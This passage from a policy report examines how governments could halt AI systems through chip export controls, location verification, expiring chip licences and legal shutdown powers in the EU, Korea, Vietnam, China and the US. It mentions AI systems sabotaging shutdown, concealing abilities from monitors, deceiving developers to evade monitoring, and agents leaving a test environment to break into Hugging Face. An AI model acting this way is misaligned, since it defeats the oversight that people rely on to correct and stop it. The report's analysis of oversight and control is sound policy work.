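- Some chips fail, and owners replace others because newer ones use less electricity. In a cut-off, owners would probably keep old chips longer, but capacity would still shrink slowly.
- Owners have not installed every chip they have bought. Running capacity could therefore keep rising for months after sales stopped.
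- Newer chips are especially good at running AI agents. Li estimates that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6 times in a year. At that pace, a one-year cut-off would leave only 22 percent of the capacity for agents that the world would otherwise have had.
- Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and a cut-off would give them a stronger reason to look.

The total also does not show who gets the chips. During a cut-off, a large developer such as OpenAI could keep growing for some time by outbidding other customers for rented chips. Smaller companies and universities would probably feel the shortage first, although they are unlikely to be the reason for the halt.

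In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues nevertheless thought that a moratorium on chip production could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without any control over existing chips. Advanced fabs are few, expensive and fragile, and rival states could confirm by satellite or from electricity use that one had closed. They rated this kind of shutdown as technologically ready. But the plan works only if dangerous AI needs more computing power than the world already has, which gets harder to believe with every quarter of chip sales. A moratorium also would not stop a dangerous model that is already running.

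### Spare parts and grounding orders

Aviation also has slow controls like these. A regulator can refuse to certify a new design or stop a factory from delivering more aircraft, but airlines will keep flying the ones they have. An airline that can't buy spare parts can fly until something wears out, then take parts from its other aircraft. The airworthiness directive acts faster because it makes the next flight unlawful. The FAA's directive grounded the MD-11 decades after the factory delivered the last one.

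Export law can sometimes still apply to a machine after its sale. BIS keeps a list of individual aircraft that companies may not service without permission. In September 2025, it removed eight aircraft of the Belarusian airline Belavia from the list so that companies could maintain them again. Such a list is practical for airliners because they are few, easy to identify and in constant need of maintenance. It would be less practical for AI chips, which number in the millions, sit indoors and can run for years with little attention from the manufacturer.

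Fabs are more like airliners, because their machines need regular servicing. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Withholding service would gradually reduce a fab's output and could eventually limit the supply of new chips, but it would not affect chips already made.

### What export controls have shown

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. These controls show how fast an order can stop legal sales, but they are an imperfect test of a full cut-off because they apply only to some buyers and officials have repeatedly tightened and loosened them.

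In April 2025 the Commerce Department suddenly began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips, which the companies had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion and AMD about $800 million for chips they already held or had committed to buy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

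Officials have loosened controls just as quickly. In January 2026 a rule that took effect on publication let companies apply to sell China the more powerful H200, with BIS deciding case by case. BIS allowed more time when it wanted existing operations to continue. In August 2025 it ended an arrangement that had let a few foreign companies import American equipment into their Chinese fabs without individual licences. BIS gave them 120 days to obtain licences and said it intended to grant those needed to keep the fabs running, but not those for expanding or upgrading them.

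Punishing violators takes far longer. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, sent about $126 million of machines to a restricted Chinese customer through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. In February 2026, it agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million, the legal maximum. Penalties may still deter companies that expect to be punished eventually, but by the time a penalty comes, the customer has had the machines for years.

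### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Smugglers have got some chips into China, but the number is unknown. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news outlet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were sending computers with Nvidia chips to China, Faisal reports.

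If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, then $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. That is enough to supply a serious AI developer, but it is probably well under 1 percent of the AI chips installed worldwide. Smuggling on this scale could defeat a ban on one company or country, but it would not replace the supply lost in a worldwide halt, which would also leave smugglers with no new legal chips to divert.

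China's own chips are the larger gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that chip controls backfired by pushing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. They note that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among its top models. But those figures measure popularity on one platform, where price matters a lot. Chinese developers have also used smuggled chips and rented American ones abroad.

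Graylin and Rosenwasser acknowledge that the H200 is better than the Chinese chips available to Chinese developers. Beijing nevertheless discouraged developers from buying it, to create demand for domestic suppliers. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under licence, according to Faisal. American controls are therefore no longer the only reason China lacks some chips, and a future American cut-off would deprive it of less. The controls also did not prevent Chinese developers from producing Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2, and they gave the United States no way to stop anyone from running those models.

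### When an export rule covers use

In November 2026 BIS extended its controls beyond the sale of chips to how some data centres use them. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could often rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS first made it public.

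The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers some changes of use after export. A data centre that legally imported chips to serve local customers could need a licence if it later used them to serve Chinese customers instead.

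Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions." BIS is using future supply to influence how companies use chips they already have. This could work on a growing cloud provider that needs new chips every year, but it would have little effect on an owner content with its existing chips. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about past data-centre arrangements open to challenge.

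### Checking where a chip is

To enforce rules about existing chips, officials first have to find them. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key that its owner cannot normally read.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the delay.

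Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the location further. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem more distant, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Faking a permitted location would require something like extracting the chip's key and using it in another device near the server.

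Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese customer renting one in Malaysia. Well-resourced adversaries might also be able to fool the system.

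In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest readiness rating. The technology has since advanced. Nvidia has a free tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, though the signed reports it relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

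The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows three methods: facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. The first two would require much less of the hardware than location signals would.

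The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The company now plans to require its own tool abroad, so the claim that tracking may be infeasible looks weak, at least for newer chips and approximate locations.

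On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and an 18-month ban on selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reports the endorsement, and Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed to join the package. Congress had not yet passed the package. Even if it does, tracking would help officials find a chip but would not let them switch it off.

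### Chips with a licence that expires

A chip could be built to stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital licence. The chip would need a protected circuit that holds its own key, recognises the licence issuer's signature, and tracks time or the amount of computing done. Renewal might work like this:

1. Before the licence expires, the chip produces a signed request with its identity and a fresh random number.
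2. The owner sends the request to the issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency.
3. The issuer checks the owner and perhaps the chip's location, then signs a new licence containing the same number. The number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
4. The chip verifies the licence and resets its counter. If no valid licence arrives in time, it slows down or stops.

A government would order a halt by telling the issuer to stop renewing licences. Japan's reactors stopped in a similar way, as each shut down for inspection and could not restart, but chip licences could expire much sooner than the 13 months between inspections. With 30-day licences and evenly spread renewals, half the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. One-day licences would work almost as fast as an airworthiness directive, but a one-day failure at the issuer could then shut down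 every hospital and bank that depended on the chips.

Many devices already check signatures before they run software, so the components are familiar. The difficult part is making a lock that holds when the owner has the chip in a laboratory and a strong incentive to break it. Barnett and colleagues also gave their lowest rating to controls built into chips, and to verifying that new chips contain them. No leading AI chip is known to need a periodically renewed government licence to run.

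Nvidia opposes such controls. It wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can disable. Part of Nvidia's argument concerns secret backdoors and would not apply to a published licensing system, but such a system could still be hacked. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could license forbidden chips, and someone who blocked renewals could turn off legitimate ones.

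Security researchers have found flaws in government controls on hardware before. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials decrypt them using stored keys. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and keep the encryption. An AI chip licence would be designed differently, but people would look for flaws in it too, and a flaw in the hardware could be impossible to fix after the chip was sold.

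Such a system would spread quickly because chip sales are growing so fast. If every new chip needed a licence from today and sales kept doubling every nine months, licensed chips would provide about 60 percent of computing power after one year and 84 percent after two. Older chips and any Chinese chips made without the lock would keep running when the licences expired.

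## Who has the legal power to order an AI halt today?

A government that has identified a dangerous AI model and the companies running it still needs legal authority to order a halt. Few AI laws grant that authority. Perez surveyed forty AI governance documents and found a binding requirement to stop in only seven, none of which covers the servers, chips or power supply.

### How Perez counted

Perez included laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He counted a stop requirement if a document gave an authority the power to order a halt, or required a company to carry out a halt or build in the ability to do so. He excluded measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

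The seven are the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Such laws are less rare than "seven out of forty" makes them look. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Another twelve are international agreements, technical standards or corporate policies, few of which could bind anyone. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen have a stop requirement.

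Some of those requirements are very narrow, however. California's applies when a company licenses its AI system to a customer who then removes the system's ability to label content as AI-generated. The company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the customer must stop using the system, but everyone else can keep using it.

Perez's survey leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities in which people now use AI, so it omits the powers governments have actually used. California stopped Cruise's taxis under its vehicle rules, Italy blocked ChatGPT under data-protection law, and the United States used export controls in June 2026. Officials without an AI law can still act, but they have to find a power made for another purpose and argue that it applies.

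Even without an AI law, courts can also halt an AI system. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident data, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or administrative law, and 13 on private claims. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. But a court can act only after someone brings a valid claim, and its order usually binds only the parties to the case.

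### Powers already in force

The table leaves out California's law, which gives no official a direct power to order a halt. Public lawyers there have to sue.

| Law | Who can order a halt | Trigger | What stops | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU | EU courts |
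| EU AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authorities | A risk to health, safety or rights, or missing paperwork | Sale of an AI system, and its use if the authority orders a recall | Usually a chance to respond first, then national courts |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system or service | General administrative law; the recipient can refuse for "good cause" |
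| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The operator's provision of the system | General administrative law |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | The responsible state agency | A serious incident | The system | General administrative law |
| China, measures of 2023 and 2026 | Several regulators | A violation that is serious or that the company refuses to correct | The service | General administrative law |

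### The European Union

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on 2 August 2026. Articles 79 to 83, which cover AI systems, began to apply the same day. Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have used these powers to halt anything yet.

Under Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

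This power is fairly strong on paper because the Commission does not have to wait for an accident. But it covers only the European market, so a developer could obey by blocking European customers and keep running the same model in the United States, as OpenAI did when Italy blocked ChatGPT. With an open-weight model, the developer could take down the download page but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

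Articles 79 to 83 deal with AI systems, the products that companies build for particular uses. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and the system starts ranking heart attacks too low:

1. The hospital must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system is a risk even when used as instructed. It must also tell the supplier and the national authority. Other hospitals can keep using the system.
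2. The authority evaluates the system. If it finds that the system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it orders the supplier to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. The supplier normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an order, unless the danger is too urgent.
4. If the supplier does not act, the authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system.
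5. If the measure proves justified, every other EU country must restrict the system too.

Article 82 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers missing documents or safety marks. The Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system, so an authority can act against systems that hospitals are already using. But the ordinary procedure is more like the ten days' notice Britain gave Whirlpool than an aircraft grounding.

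The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. It gives the button to the people who oversee the system for the company using it, and Perez points out that no public authority can order them to press it. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including the button and the hospital's duty to suspend, until December 2027 or later. A delay would leave national authorities with fewer breaches to act on.

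### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's law grants the broadest emergency power of the seven. Since 2020, the head of any central government agency has been able to ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency need not show that the company broke a rule.

But nobody has to build the shutdown function, because the science minister can only recommend it. The law also doesn't put any agency in charge, so in an emergency the transport and health ministries might each wait for the other or send conflicting requests. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does little about this. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation. It also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work, which suggests lawmakers were still unsure how to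 carry out a power they had created in 2020.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. A state agency can also require a suspension when necessary, even if the developer is already responding. For systems that were running before the law took effect, the authority can act before an incident if it finds that a system risks causing serious harm. This wider power lasts only for a transition period, which ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in health care, education and finance. After that, officials will apparently be able to act only once an incident has occurred.

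China's regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service. They usually issue warnings, public criticism and a deadline for corrections first, but can skip these steps if the circumstances are serious. China's 2023 measures on generative AI were written largely to control information, and they require providers to stop generating any illegal content they discover. Under measures that took effect in July 2026, providers of AI that imitates human interaction, such as companion chatbots, must limit or stop their service and keep the records if they discover a major security threat.

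Fines under the 2026 measures reach 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), so a large company would have more to fear from losing the service. But under both sets of measures, regulators act on services, and closing a service would not stop downloaded copies of its model from running.

### Why American AI rules confer no power to halt

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, on advanced AI, about a week before the export-control order against Anthropic. It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government certain frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on this arrangement expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. The order gives security tasks to five senior officials but does not designate any of them to order a halt.

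In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for stopping a model. Trump called it "morally binding". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor cannot order a developer to stop, even after finding a danger.

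California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One example is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The law doesn't give the office or the police any power to stop the model. California can penalise a developer for failing to report an incident, but SB 53 contains no penalty for leaving the model on.

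New York's RAISE Act works similarly, with reports going to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Lawmakers replaced the original version in March 2026, and the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Officials could learn sooner under these laws that something has gone wrong, which matters because OpenAI took four days to trace the July break-in to its own agents. But they would need powers from other laws to act on what they learned.

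### Stretching a general emergency law

Three older federal laws give the president wide powers in an emergency. Congress wrote none of them for AI, so a president who used one to halt a model would rely on an untested interpretation.

**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 is the usual basis for American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The order can take effect immediately, and wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Trump used this law for his January 2021 order on foreign cloud customers.

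The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, though, and an American model that escapes its American developer's control does not obviously qualify. The government could argue that foreign hackers might use the model, and point to the developer's foreign customers and investors as the foreign interest. These arguments might justify cutting off foreigners, as the June order did, but they are weaker grounds for cutting off Americans.

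The law also bars the president from using it to regulate the exchange of "information or informational materials" with other countries, which would seem to include a chatbot's answers. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exemption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs, despite its broad wording about regulating imports, so courts might also reject an attempt to stretch it to cover an AI halt.

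**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and decide how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce Department regulations under the act also allow directives requiring a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or stop using particular facilities, although the act is best known for making companies produce things. In April 2020, officials used the allocation power to keep exporters from sending scarce masks and gloves abroad.

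A US president could try to use an allocation directive under the Defense Production Act to order a data centre to stop running an AI model. The act protects companies from liability for obeying an order, so a cloud provider would have less reason to fear a lawsuit from its customer. But the order must promote the national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A developer could also argue that allocation means moving scarce resources to a more important use, and that leaving chips idle doesn't do this. The maximum criminal penalty for disobeying is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so the fine alone would not deter a large company. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

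Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close radio stations in a national emergency, and facilities for "wire communication" during a war or threat of war. Communications law defines wire communication to include the equipment and services that carry signals over cables. The president might therefore be able to disconnect a data centre from the internet, which would cut off its users.

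Disconnecting a data center from the internet would not stop its chips, so a developer could keep using the model on site. It would also cut off every other customer there. Section 706 of the Communications Act requires the government to pay just compensation, whereas it owed Air Pegasus none when flight restrictions ruined the company's heliport business in 2001. The section's power over cables applies only during a war or the threat of one, so an accident at an AI company would not be enough to invoke it.

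The Defense Production Act seems the most usable of the three against an American developer, because it needs neither a foreign threat nor a war. The developer would still have a good case against an order to halt. It might obey anyway, as companies usually did in earlier halts, particularly if it needed the government as a customer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The clearest proposal for stopping a running model is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take steps such as stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending a particular account or type of use, or shutting the system down.

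The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
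- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects the bill to cover frontier developers and the first companies to build on their models, but not ordinary businesses that use a chatbot.

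A company would have to keep the ability to carry out these measures. Unlike in Korea, the government would therefore not be relying on a shutdown function that might not exist. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which Homeland Security would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

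This is close to the FAA's procedure for the 737 MAX, but with much larger penalties. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one day would equal about two weeks of its AI revenue.

The bill's trigger is much narrower than the FAA's, however. The FAA can ground an aircraft type because an unsafe condition is likely to develop, whereas the bill requires an incident to have happened already. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people look for an AI system's flaws. The government's concern about Fable 5 in June 2026 came from researchers testing its safeguards, so the bill would probably not have authorised the government's order.

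The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Lieu cited the break-in as a reason for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have this situation in mind.

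The bill also does not clearly cover a model that a company uses only internally, although it might if the company also sells access to others. It contains no order to a company that only rents out servers, or to a chip maker or electricity supplier. By contrast, California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required some operators of computing clusters to maintain the ability to shut down customers' work.

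### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three other proposals would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares these proposals, as described by Hashim and colleagues, with the Kill Switch Act.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Trigger | What it would stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | A running system or some of its uses | In a House subcommittee |
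| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The government, through the new regulator | A model is dangerous | The dangerous model | Revised by its Democratic sponsor; not law |
| MONITOR Act | The government, through the new regulator | A model lacks approval or is dangerous | Release of the model | Announced for introduction in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | A model is unacceptably dangerous, or there is an emergency | Release, and dangerous models in an emergency | Discussion draft |

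Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revised version adds a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards. Without those standards, a regulator would have fewer criteria for deciding whether to block a model, and a company could more easily call the decision arbitrary. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

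Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to his announcement, which Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. This requirement makes it the closest of the four proposals to aviation's type certificate. How useful it would be in an emergency depends on whether officials could suspend an approval after release. If they couldn't, the law would control new models but not those already running.

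Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Testing before internal use could help with a gap in the June order, which let Anthropic's American employees keep using both models. Jacobs also described an emergency power for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", which officials could use without waiting for deaths or sabotage (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

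The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary might have to judge an emergency without the evaluators meant to provide the evidence. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three Commerce proposals and the delay its biggest problem.

Other drafts show how much people disagree about what should trigger a block. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Anthropic has accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is set by statute and based on technical facts. However, its confidential draft would allow this only if a model threatened more than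 $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026).

A numerical threshold protects a company from a halt based on vague suspicion. But to meet it, officials would have to estimate damage that has not happened yet, and the company would probably know more about the model than they do. The FAA did not have to predict a number of deaths before it grounded the MD-11.

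None of these proposals is likely to become law this year. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. A proposed British amendment would provide for shutting down data centres, which the Kill Switch Act does not cover. It could stop chips in Britain, including any running downloaded copies of a model. But many of the models that British people use run in other countries, and closing British data centres would not stop those copies.

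### AI is lawful by default

An airline needs permission to fly and a power company needs a licence to run a reactor, but almost everywhere a developer can train and run an AI model without permission. An official therefore usually has to find a breach, an incident or a danger before ordering an AI halt. In 1979 the FAA could suspend the DC-10's certificate on little more than a doubt about its design, which an AI regulator normally couldn't do because there would be no certificate to suspend.

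This default also affects who must produce the evidence. After a grounding, the manufacturer and airlines must satisfy the regulator before the aircraft can fly again, whereas officials who order an AI company to halt may have to defend the order in court with information mostly from the company. European hospitals also have to judge an AI system's risk largely from its supplier's instructions. Perez found only two powers triggered by risk that do not depend on the regulated company's own judgement: Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems.

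China is a partial exception to the default. Providers of certain public generative AI services must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This gives regulators something like a permit they can withhold, but only for services offered to the public. A company can still run a model internally without one.

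## What would it take to supply the missing conditions, and at what cost?

Legislatures could start requiring permission to train and run AI models. They could also make companies keep a working way to stop their systems, or require them to register their chips and data centres. Supporters have developed versions of all three ideas. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave an early indication of some of the costs.

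### Licensing frontier models

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the general form of such a system, called approval regulation. A regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates new medicines this way and can take them off the market later. It also has influence over drug makers between decisions, because their newest products tend to be the most profitable and each one needs its approval. AI developers replace their best models every few months, so they might depend on a regulator's goodwill even more.

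Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a similar power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the government's order. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too vague for legislators to target, so Anthropic supported laws that required only transparency. He now wants binding rules modelled on the FAA's. A qualified outside evaluator would test the most capable models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

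The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay proposes more limited powers than the comparison with aircraft suggests. In one version, a government agency could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could not act on its own assessment of the danger, whereas the FAA did so when it grounded the DC-10. The agency would also have to sue, although in an emergency it might be able to impose temporary measures first. These would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

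OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. Under that proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to preserve its dominance. The framework partly addresses this concern by exempting developers that earn at most $500 million a year from AI and spend at most $1 billion a year on AI research. But a growing rival would still face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

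*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers whether a government could require approval to train a model, publish its weights, or offer access to it over the internet. It concludes that such a system can be constitutional in the United States, even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the procedure lets developers contest a decision.

How much a halt can stop depends on which step requires approval. A regulator could stop a hosted service by suspending approval to offer it over the internet. Suspending approval to publish weights would not affect copies people had already downloaded, so the regulator would have to refuse approval before publication. Requiring approval for training would also cover models that a company builds only for its own use, which the June order left running.

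The United States may already have part of an AI licensing system without a statute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October the administration had still not published the system's framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Can officials define one model?

Two MD-11s are similar enough that a fault in one is evidence about the other. AI models are much easier to change than aircraft. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many companies can fine-tune a model by adjusting its weights, or add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in several steps. Either can change how dangerous the model is. A regulator then has to decide when a changed model needs new approval and whether test results for one version apply to another.

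Suppose a regulator suspends approval for a model after someone uses it to attack a power grid. A law firm has fine-tuned a copy to review contracts, and another company has combined it with a second model to answer customers' questions. If the order covers only the original model, both products might keep running, although they may have the same dangerous ability. Extending the order to everything derived from the original would stop many harmless products.

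*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes defining a model narrowly, as its trained weights and their architecture (how the weights fit together). A shutdown order using that definition would be precise, but it would also have to mention modified versions, because fine-tuning changes the weights. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 included modified versions under the developer's control.

Regulators must also decide which models need approval. S.B. 1047 set its threshold by the amount of computing used in training. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They propose regulating the company instead, perhaps once its annual spending on AI research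 passes a set amount. By their count, only five to ten American firms develop frontier models.

Regulating the company would work more like an airline's operating certificate than an aircraft's type certificate. It could cover the company's internal models, whatever their size or design. But if officials could only suspend the company's licence, they would have to stop all its models to stop one. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose a suspension power.

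The definition problem seems manageable for a hosted model. Its developer knows which versions it is running, and in June the Commerce Department needed only two product names. Airlines modify aircraft too, and the FAA requires separate approval for major changes. The problem is much harder once copies leave the developer.

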